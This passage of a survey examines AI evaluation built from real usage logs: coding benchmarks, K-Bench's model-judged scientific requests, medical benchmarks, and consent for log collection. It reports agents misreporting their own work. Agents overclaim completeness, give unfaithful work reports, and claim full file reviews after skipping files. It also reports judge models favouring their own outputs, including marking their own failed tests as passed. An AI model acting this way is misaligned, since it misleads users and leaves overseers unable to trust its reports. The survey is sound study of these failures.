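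A test may also have nothing to do with the requested change, so an agent reads each candidate test and checks whether it depends on the changed code. The agent judged 43 of 50 pairs of tests and changes correctly, although three of the 25 it approved were irrelevant. Human reviewers initially agreed on only 70% of the pairs, so careful human labelling would also have contained errors.

REAP runs tests repeatedly, as described earlier, because flaky tests can fail from a server fault or a timeout. In the first version of the pipeline, some tests failed for such reasons before the change and passed afterwards. A model could pass these tests without changing any code, which inflated the scores. REAP also drops requests that mention the original change by its identifier, because an agent could look up that change and copy the answer.

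Jha and colleagues also used Harvest to compare harnesses. Giving a basic agent files of notes about Meta's code raised its success rate by 6.4 points but made it about 32% slower. The notes did not help an agent with better tools. CursorBench rankings could change if developers used the models in a different agent.

Harvest's median solution changes 39 lines, compared with 181 for CursorBench, although both sets come from real sessions at software companies. Some of this gap probably arises because Harvest uses only sessions with a single request and a result that tests can check.

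In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the developers whose sessions became tasks also checked the results, which neither company reports doing. They endorsed more than 94% of the reconstructed sessions, task descriptions and grading criteria they reviewed.

### EDIT-Bench: requests from outside developers

For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected requests from people outside their own organisation by offering free access to AI models through an extension for a popular code editor. A developer highlights some code, types an instruction such as "do not use R style, use python style", and accepts or rejects the result. The extension records the request and the surrounding code if the developer's privacy settings allow it.

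The 458 users accepted 2,672 edits. About 1,700 were in Python or JavaScript, and about 470 of those remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates and trivial requests. They managed to build working tests for 109 of the remaining requests, which they translated into other languages to make 540 problems. Coding agents could set up the software for each problem but wrote poor tests, often ones that just looked for particular text in the code, so five experienced programmers wrote the tests.

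Only one of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved more than 60% of the problems. All the models are now old, but two findings support Cursor's criticism of public tests. The instructions for the harder half of the problems were just over a fifth as long as usual, which suggests that short requests are harder. The models also did best at fixing bugs, averaging 52.2%, and worst at adding features, averaging 39.6%. Additions made up 43% of the problems and bug fixes only 22%, so a benchmark of only bug fixes would have overstated how well these models handled the full mix.

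The comparison with other benchmarks is less convincing. EDIT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, and 0.32 with SWE-bench, each across 17 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.24 correlation runs from about −0.27 to 0.65. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking was 0.11 across 30 models. The paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for this, but the correct value for those numbers is about 0.56. Low agreement with other tests also would not show that EDIT-Bench predicts live use. A better check would be to compare its scores with the extension's records of which of two models' edits users preferred.

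### Live experiments, shadow runs and offline tests

Jha and colleagues describe three ways to find out how well a new model works in a product. In a live experiment, some users get the new model and others keep the old one. In a shadow run, the new model also processes live requests, but users never see its output. In an offline test, the new model attempts stored tasks.

| | Live experiment | Shadow run | Offline test |
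|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks | Depends on traffic | Fast |
| Main cost | Engineers' time and possible harm to users | Running a second model | Building and refreshing tasks |
| Repeatability | Low, because users and requests change | Low, because outputs and surroundings change | Highest, because the tasks stay the same |
| Captures users' reactions | Yes | No | No |

Live experiments are slow partly because they need a lot of data. Suppose developers keep half of an agent's edits, and a company wants to detect a change of one percentage point. A common rule of thumb for the number of sessions in each group is

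n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the current rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 40,000 sessions per group. An offline test avoids the wait but is usually too small to detect such a difference.

Offline tests are not perfectly repeatable either. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* includes an open set of 242 tasks, and researchers ran each combination of model and harness three times on each task. The outcome varied within 22.8% of these sets of three runs.

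A live experiment shows how people react to a model, but their reactions can mislead. The essay on CursorBench describes a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 16 experienced developers fixed real issues in large open-source projects. They were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but a company that relies on signs of user satisfaction could still choose a model that feels fast over one that saves time.

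## Scientific requests graded without an answer key: K-Bench

A program can check whether a bug fix works, but it can't check a lot of scientific work. For example, if a researcher sends an agent three papers and asks whether an effect replicates, there is no answer key for grading the response. K-Bench 01, which the company K-Dense released in August 2026, keeps the kind of request that RealClawBench left out and uses model judges to grade the work.

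### How K-Bench works

K-Dense sells K-Dense Web, an AI agent for scientists. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company, sampled 200 sessions from its logs and dropped 22 that at least one model refused. They kept the user's first message from each of the other 178 sessions word for word, along with any attached files. They did this under the product's terms of service, without asking users individually. About 70% of the requests came with files.

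Nine models attempted each request once, which made 1,602 runs. Every model worked in the same simple harness, with a command line, file tools and web search.

Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max, then judged and scored every run. The first two were also among the nine models under test. Each judge saw the request, the final answer and a summary of what the agent had done, and could open the files it had produced. The researchers removed the models' names.

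The rubric has eight dimensions: task fulfilment, scientific accuracy, reasoning, tool use, data handling, quality of the output files, communication, and honesty. Each judge scores every dimension from 0 to 10, with written descriptions for 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. For data handling, a model gets 0 if it claims to have analysed data it never opened, and 3 if it swaps the user's files for simulated data without telling them. In general, an 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Each judge also gives an overall score and decides whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up.

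### What the judges marked down

The runs averaged 6.22 for scientific accuracy and 7.33 for communication, and every model scored higher on communication. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the models present their work better than they do it. That is plausible, but the agreement across all nine models is weaker support than it seems, because the same judges scored every model. If those judges are harsher about accuracy than about style, every model will show the gap.

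Comparing the gap between communication and accuracy scores across models is more informative, because constant harshness in the grading cancels out. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2.3 points higher for communication than for accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.7 points higher.

Of the 1,602 runs, 47.9% left no output file, but some requests need only a written answer. A majority of judges were fully satisfied with 37.5% of the runs that left no file, compared with 42.4% of the rest. A better estimate of the problem of missing files is the 22.6% of assessments in which a judge noted that a promised or clearly required file was missing.

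On 12.4% of the requests, no model satisfied a majority of judges. On another 23 requests, exactly one model did, Claude Opus 5 in 14 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven. A laboratory might therefore get more done with both models than with either alone, although each model had only one attempt at each request, so some of these successes were probably luck.

### Overclaiming

The judges could also tag each run with any of 16 kinds of failure. The most common was overclaiming, where the final answer overstates the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. Judges tagged it in 31.4% of assessments. At least one judge tagged it in 54.4% of runs, but all three judges tagged it in only 12.9%.

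Human reviewers have found a similar problem in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. In one session, an agent said its change would make sure certain database tables existed, but its code threw away every command that would have created them. The user found out when the same errors came back. In a separate set of cases where users challenged such claims, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

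The differences between models are less certain. K-Bench's judges tagged GPT-5.6 Sol for overclaiming on 6.4% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 on 32.6%. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested both models on five constructed tasks that involved reviewing a set of files. A program checked whether the agent had seen at least one unique line from every file. A model judge then classified what the agent said about any gap:

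| Share of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 41% | 39% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 3% | 25% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 22% | 0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 34% | 36% |

Sol's large advantage disappears on these tasks, and Opus disclosed gaps much more often. The tasks and harnesses differ from K-Bench's, which may explain some of the change, and so may the judges. Sol made a third of K-Bench's assessments, so it could have produced almost all of the 32.6% by tagging nearly every Opus run. Sol's own low rate is more reliable, because even if Sol never tagged its own work, the other two judges tagged that work at most 9.6% of the time. The judge in the file-review test was Claude Opus 4.8, which may have graded a model from its own family leniently.

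The program checks which files the agent opened, so its result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Smyth and colleagues could run this check because they had built the tasks and knew which files a complete review required. Nobody has a list of required files for most of K-Bench's requests.

### What short questions would miss

Most exam-style benchmarks ask short questions that need no files. K-Bench's results suggest that such questions would make weak models look better than they are in use:

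| Model | No files | With files | Shortest quarter of requests | Longest quarter of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.98 | 8.06 | 8.31 | 7.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.73 | 7.57 | 7.96 | 7.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.84 | 7.30 | 7.18 | 7.02 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.23 | 5.68 | 6.38 | 5.24 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.29 | 3.84 | 5.47 | 3.69 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.69 | 2.40 | 4.87 | 1.51 |

The median request is 96 bytes in the shortest quarter, about one sentence, and 6,217 bytes in the longest, roughly a thousand words. The models rank almost the same on both, but the gap between Sol and Nemotron grows from 3.4 points to 6.0. A test with only short requests would have produced nearly the right ranking, but it wouldn't have shown how badly the weaker models do on long requests. It would also have put Sol's score well above 8.

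Files matter in a similar way. A majority of judges were fully satisfied with 50.7% of runs on requests without files, but with only 23.5% of runs on requests with four or more. Overclaiming appeared in 25.4% of assessments when requests had no files and 33.9% when they did. Judges marked data handling as not applicable 87% of the time when requests had no files, so a test without files would barely measure it.

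These comparisons don't prove that files or length cause the failures, since scientists may attach files to problems that are harder anyway. In EDIT-Bench, by contrast, the harder coding requests were shorter. A short coding request leaves a lot to guess, while a long scientific request usually contains more work. Grading may also contribute to the pattern, because without an answer key, judges can mark a model down only for requirements they notice, and a one-sentence request states few.

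### Agreement on order but not on level

These are the overall scores for the top five models, with each judge's scores shown separately:

| Model | All judges | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Grok 4.5 as judge | Qwen3.8 Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.04 | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.61 | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.46 | 7.17 | 7.49 | 7.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.17 | 6.15 | 7.54 | 7.81 |
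| Grok 4.5 | 6.96 | 6.15 | 7.26 | 7.46 |

Brueckner and colleagues measure agreement on the order with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all judges rank the models identically and 0 if their rankings have nothing in common:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across all judges and the average of those totals. For three judges and nine models, S is 515.5 and W is 0.955.

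That is very high, but much of the agreement comes from the bottom four models, which all three judges put in the same order. For the top five alone, the same formula gives about 0.73, so the judges agree less about the models a buyer is most likely to choose between.

The judges agree even less about how good the work is. Across all nine models, Sol gave an average score of 5.37 and Qwen gave 6.38. Sol rated 22.2% of runs fully satisfactory, and Qwen 48.9%. No model averages 8 under Sol's scoring, but two do under each of the other judges' scoring. The judges disagreed most about scientific accuracy, where two judges' scores for the same run differed by 1.47 points on average. A claim such as "no model is good enough for scientists" therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge.

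### A judge that favours its own work

Sol is the only judge that puts Sol first. A strict judge could do this honestly if its own work really were the best, so Brueckner and colleagues use a formula that tries to remove both strictness and quality. For a judge j, the self-preference is

SPⱼ = (own score from j − others' score from j) − (j's score from peers − others' score from peers)

The first bracket is how far judge j puts its own runs above the other models' runs. The second is the same gap according to the other two judges. A strict judge lowers both scores in the first bracket, so its strictness cancels out. If a model's work really is better, both brackets grow, so quality cancels too. For Sol, the result is

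(7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 2.84 − 2.01 = 0.83

For Grok 4.5 it is only 0.11. Sol's 0.83 is about twice its 0.42-point lead over Opus in the pooled ranking.

The formula assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model, which Sol was not. It scored Opus 1.82 points lower than the other judges did, but the much weaker Gemma 4 only 0.37 points lower, partly because a poor score can't be lowered as far. The four strongest models from other companies make a fairer comparison. Sol scored them an average of 1.53 points lower than the other judges did, and itself only 0.21 points lower, which implies a self-preference of about 1.3 points. By the same comparison, it favoured GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, by about 1.1 points.

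All these figures measure disagreement with the other judges, which isn't necessarily error. Sol might be detecting real mistakes in its rivals' work that the other judges miss. Ruling that out requires tasks with known answers, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used. On a set of programming problems, the older GPT-5 wrongly marked its own failed tests as passed about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. On a separate test of following instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

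*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Sol and seven other models as judges. Each model answered 620 real questions from clinicians and ranked all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, and Sol's bias was the largest, at 2.94 places out of a possible seven. Hiding the models' names, as in K-Bench, did not reduce the average bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the judges are probably responding to familiar style or reasoning.

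Without Sol's verdicts, Opus leads K-Bench by 8.22 to 8.10. K-Dense's *Introducing K-Bench 01* points out that Qwen, the only judge with no model in the contest, also ranks Opus first. But Qwen's gap is only 0.09 points, and the margin of error on the pooled difference between the two models is about 0.2, so the safest reading is a tie.

### No human check

No human scored any of the 1,602 runs, and models can make the same mistakes, so the judges' agreement on order is weak evidence that the order is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and those from the same developer.

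In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other about how comprehensive the answers were far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average (0.16 to 0.33). The humans disagreed so much that their average is an unreliable standard, so the judges may be somewhat better than these correlations suggest.

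*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) is more encouraging. It reviews 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. K-Bench's judges could be anywhere in that range, or outside it. Adding more judges wouldn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and using more of them did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. Having scientists grade even a hundred of K-Bench's runs would give a much better idea of what a score of 8 means.

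### The 22 refused requests

K-Bench excludes the 22 requests that at least one model refused on safety grounds, so a model's results are the same whether it refused all of them or none.

The difference could matter a lot to a user. Suppose one model averages 8.0 on the 178 shared requests but refuses the other 22, while a second averages 7.5 on the shared requests and refuses nothing. If refusals count as 0 and the second model also averages 7.5 on the other 22, the first model's average over all 200 requests is 7.1, below the second's 7.5.

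A refusal doesn't always deserve a 0, because some of the 22 requests may have been dangerous. These 22 are probably the most informative requests in the sample about safety. They could show which models refuse harmless biology questions and which help with harmful ones, but someone would have to read the requests and decide which are harmful.

Smyth and colleagues handled refusals differently. When Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of their five tasks, they scored it on the other two. This makes the refusals visible, but the model's results no longer cover the same tasks as its competitors'. Publishing each model's refusal rate next to its score on the requests that all the models answered would keep the refusals visible and the scores comparable.

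### One company's users and product

K-Bench's sample represents the users of one product, and only 17 of its requests concern chemistry, drugs or materials. The average scores in the four fields it covers differ by 0.2 points, so a different mix of those fields would hardly change the results. A larger uncertainty is whether scientists who already use an AI agent ask for the same things as those who don't.

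The test also doesn't measure what K-Dense's own customers get. K-Dense Web gives models access to more than 200 databases and adds instructions for scientific work. The researchers left all of this out, so they tested real requests on a different system from the one their writers had used.

K-Dense has a commercial interest in the result, because low scores for models on their own help sell its platform, which is built around them. Its announcement presents the platform as a remedy for the failures it lists, especially overclaiming. K-Bench can't support that claim, because nobody ran the platform on the same 178 requests. Extra instructions can also make an agent perform worse. In another study, summarised in K-Dense's *Publications*, giving an agent a detailed profile of a scientific profession lowered its success rate on 60 bioinformatics problems from 56.7% to 46.7%.

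K-Dense acknowledges on its *Benchmarks* page that grading its own platform is a "real conflict of interest". It plans to release the K-Bench scores, which would let outsiders check the arithmetic. But the requests and the models' work stay private, so outsiders can't regrade the runs or test a new model. They could still apply the published rubric to requests from another scientific service, using judges that aren't also being evaluated.

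## Medical tests: exams, clinicians' chats and the public

Nobody has compared K-Bench's scores with what scientists got out of the agents' work. Medicine has better evidence on this point. Researchers have tested language models on exam questions, on conversations written by doctors and on simulated patients. In one randomised experiment, members of the public using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone.

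### Exam questions

MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, consists of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in one paragraph, including the relevant history and test results, and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The model picks one of several answers, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. Human candidates need roughly 60% to pass the exam.

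Google's Med-PaLM scored about 67% on MedQA in late 2022, and its successor scored 86.5% the next year. By 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores, so MedQA is no longer useful for comparing them.

These questions also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) points out that they summarize the symptoms and test results up front and offer a fixed list of answers. A model can get full marks even if, with a real patient, it would settle on a diagnosis too early or order every test available.

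### When members of the public use the chatbot

Models' excellent exam results left open how well they would work with people who have no medical training, as CHUV's *Le diagnostic médical par IA mis à l’épreuve du grand public* (2026), a review from Lausanne's university hospital, notes. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.)

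The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and wrote ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

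| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

The task was easier for the models alone because they received the whole scenario, while a participant had to decide what to type. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information, according to Nature Asia (2026). Someone with gallstones might mention stomach pain without saying where it hurts. The chatbots also gave some misleading or incorrect answers.

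Many participants failed to name a relevant condition even after the chatbot had mentioned one. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So at most about half of the correct suggestions made it into participants' final answers. At that rate, even a chatbot that always mentioned a relevant condition would lead only about half of its users to the right answer.

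Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this result. They looked at the models' scores on exam questions that matched the scenarios, and they repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World* reports that neither predicted how badly people would do. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, which fits the evidence from τ-bench that simulated users gave their details too readily.

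The study included only three models, so it provides little evidence about whether exam scores rank models correctly. It provides much stronger evidence that exam scores overstate how well people will do with a model's help.

The three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions and state its main conclusion more clearly, which could help with both sources of error. How much it would help is unknown and can't be inferred from a higher exam score.

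The experiment is also a constructed test, although real people took part. They read about an illness they did not have, so they couldn't check how they felt when the chatbot asked a question, and they had less reason to answer carefully. Logs from a health chatbot would contain questions from people who are actually ill, but would rarely show what those people did next or what the right diagnosis was. Because the researchers had set up the scenarios, they knew the diagnosis and could record what participants did next.

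### How HealthBench Professional scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, replaced multiple-choice questions with 5,000 conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against rubrics physicians had written. Its grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

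In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. It has 525 conversations selected from 15,079. The model writes the next reply, and a model judge scores it against a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the basic formula:

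score = points earned / positive points available

The benchmark score is the average over all 525 cases. Some criteria carry negative points. Suppose a doctor asks which painkiller to give a patient with kidney disease, and the rubric has these four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | +8 | Yes |
| Warns against ibuprofen | +7 | Yes |
| Asks what else the patient takes | +5 | No |
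| Gives an unsafe dose | −10 | Yes |

The answer earns 8 + 7 − 10 = 5 of the 20 positive points, or 25%. The benchmark score therefore reflects the points that answers earn, not the percentage of answers that are right. A score of 59 could mean that almost every answer was acceptable but left out things the physicians wanted, or that many answers were excellent and some were dangerous.

### Why "real clinician chats" are not a sample of use

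The title of OpenAI's paper calls the test material "real clinician chats". The clinicians are real, but OpenAI recruited them to write these conversations, and a doctor writing test material may ask different things from one with a patient waiting. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes the conversations in both benchmarks as realistic, a more modest claim, since a conversation can be realistic even if clinicians rarely have one like it.

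OpenAI then kept about one conversation in 29. Roughly a third of the final cases come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. As with WildBench and Arena-Hard, this selection makes the test better at distinguishing between models but worse at estimating how often they succeed.

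Anyone who knew which cases OpenAI had oversampled could partly correct for this by giving those cases less weight. This would produce an estimate for the original 15,079 conversations, but not for clinicians' everyday questions, because those conversations did not come from a log of everyday use.

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical professionals, doctors tried the product in their daily work in 6,924 conversations. They rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional.

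The two results are compatible, because the benchmark has harder questions and deducts points for omissions that a busy doctor might not notice or mind. A hospital that wants to know how often its staff will get an acceptable answer should give more weight to the 99.6%, while a developer looking for things to fix will learn more from the benchmark.

The 99.6% figure is probably somewhat too high, because doctors often ask about things they don't know and may miss mistakes in the answers. Even if it is right, a service that gave a million responses a week would produce about 4,000 unsafe or inaccurate ones.

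### Launch scores and the physicians' 43.7

OpenAI published these scores with the benchmark:

| System | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

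The clinicians' product beat the plain GPT-5.4 model by 10.9 points, while GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.7 by only 1.1. The software around a model can evidently matter more than the choice of model, at least on OpenAI's test of its own product.

The physicians had unlimited time and web access, so their score of 43.7 is a serious baseline for writing answers to these questions, but it doesn't measure how well they treat patients. Answers earn points for everything they cover, so a doctor writing to a colleague may lose points by leaving out what the colleague already knows. OpenAI chose hard cases partly by looking for models' weaknesses, which should, if anything, have favoured the physicians in the comparison.

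### How the setup changes the score

Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, a company that built a competing system called MDIA. Their paper shows how much a HealthBench Professional score depends on details missing from the headline number.

In 115 of the 525 cases, the user asks a follow-up question. For example, one user asks what the FODMAP diet is and then asks for a table of permitted foods. The standard harness that Cruz and Rey-Blanco started from passed on only the last message, so their system had to produce a table without the name of the diet. When they supplied the whole conversation, the score rose from 61.0% to 66.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The gain came entirely from those 115 cases, whose scores rose by more than 20 points on average.

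The judge made a similar difference. One version of MDIA scored 61.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 67.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

MDIA's final version scored 62.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 3.7 points above ChatGPT for Clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco acknowledge that this lead is within the noise. More seriously, they developed MDIA on the test itself. They chose three specialties for extra medical knowledge partly because the system had lost many points there, and they eventually required a run on all 525 cases before adopting any change. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to new questions.

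They had good reason to use all the cases, because smaller samples had misled them. One change appeared to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 points on the full set. A separate set of cases not used during development would have given a fairer final score.

### Raw and length-adjusted scores

A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, so HealthBench Professional also has a length-adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper on AI for inclusive healthcare, uses the adjusted score because length can influence automated grading.

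The highest length-adjusted score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard in July 2026 was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard tracked only three models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones since. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, had a raw score of 62.4, which cannot be meaningfully compared with Sol's score because only Sol's is adjusted for length. LLM Reference also warns against comparing OpenAI's published figures with Anthropic's.

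The same problem makes progress since April hard to measure. OpenAI's best plain model gained about 12 points in three months if the launch scores are length-adjusted, but the real gain could be larger if they are raw. The comparison between MDIA and ChatGPT for Clinicians has this weakness too, since the formula Cruz and Rey-Blanco give has no correction for length.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

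Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) requires a model to request information about a case, whereas HealthBench Professional provides all the information the model will get before it answers. Nori and colleagues built the first version of SDBench from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult cases.

Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The doctor or AI system taking the test can ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the test-taker asks for. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

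The published cases don't include results for every test someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper returned such results as unavailable, but this revealed which lines of enquiry were wrong. Nori and colleagues therefore had it generate invented results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

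Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. In 2025 the panel mainly saved money. OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an estimated $7,850 per case, while MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 79.9% correctly at $2,397.

An updated study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). IT之家 reports that the study's data suggest much of the improvement in accuracy came from stronger underlying models.

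The physicians were generalists working alone. Patients like these usually see a specialist or a team, so the 36% is a poor estimate of how often hospitals solve such cases.

Microsoft also added more typical cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency department visits. MAI-DxO was right on 80% of these and physicians on 47%. This comparison is more relevant to everyday medicine because the cases come from records of ordinary care rather than a journal's selection of puzzles. In that respect the test resembles one built from usage logs, although the records describe hospital visits rather than anyone's use of an AI system.

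The physicians' 47% may reflect the simulation as much as their skill, because they had to work from text, without seeing or examining the patient. The gap was smaller in another study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model received the patients' records and history. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Both gaps favour the AI, but they can't be compared directly because the cases, models and scoring differ.

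Together these results are good evidence that AI systems can choose useful questions and tests and use what they learn to reach the right diagnosis, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with patients. The Gatekeeper answers precise questions accurately and in clinical language, while participants in the experiment with the public often left things out or got them wrong. A system that does well with the Gatekeeper could do much worse with a frightened patient who has forgotten the name of a medicine. SDBench also doesn't test whether a correct diagnosis would have led to better treatment.

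Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Microsoft has not given a start date.

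## Privacy and consent in collecting logs

The doctors who wrote the conversations in HealthBench Professional knew they were producing test material, but people whose usage logs become a test were usually trying to get something done, and some never learn that their logs were used. Permission to use the logs ranges from two explicit agreements to a clause in the terms of service. The type of permission affects what the test's builders can publish, who can repeat their work, and whose requests the test contains.

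### What users agreed to

WildChat had the clearest consent. As Zhao, Ren and colleagues explain in *WildChat* (2024), users had to pass two screens before they reached the free chatbot. The first was a notice that the researchers could use the data for research and product development, keep them as long as necessary, and publish or share them. The second was a pop-up where users had to confirm that they agreed to publication.

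Software then removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifying details in ten languages. The researchers published the conversations with each user's country and state, some browser details, and a hash of the IP address (a code computed from it). WildChat's creators have since redacted data when users asked, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026).

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) relied on a website's terms of use, which visitors had to accept, as consent to collect the million chats in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. This is weaker evidence of agreement than a yes to a separate question, because people often accept such terms without reading them. The researchers tried to remove every conversation that contained identifying information and published the rest as raw text, including unsafe conversations that could help safety research. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*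 (2025), which uses these chats, reports that their licence forbids trying to identify anyone or passing the data on to third parties. Read literally, the ban on passing on data would stop test builders from publishing tests that reprint the conversations.

OpenAI used private logs to study how well it could predict a model's behaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. ChatGPT's consumer plans allow this by default, so some of these users may never have changed the setting. Software removed account links and identifying details before the researchers used the conversations, and the researchers published only rates and statistical comparisons.

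Brueckner and colleagues did much less to protect users' data when they built K-Bench. They relied on terms of service that permit K-Dense to analyse submissions for product research and evaluation. They sent the requests and attached files to nine outside model providers without redacting anything or checking for identifying details. The providers' systems ran with zero retention, so the providers did not keep the content or train on it, but it still reached more companies than users probably expected. A third of the requests (59 of 178) concerned clinical or health topics, so the files may have named patients.

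The employees' organisation authorised the use of their sessions for RealClawBench in advance under its own data and privacy procedures, which is not the same as asking each employee for consent. Lv and colleagues screened the sessions for personal details, passwords and confidential material, and replaced what they could. Human reviewers then checked every task and rejected any they could not make safe without changing its meaning. A later audit of all 281 tasks found no remaining private details.

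| Collection | Permission | What the builders removed | What they published | Who can repeat the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Two explicit agreements | Identifying details that software found | Conversations, location, hashed IP addresses | Anyone |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Site's terms of use | Conversations with identifying information, where found | Conversations, including unsafe ones | Anyone who accepts the licence |
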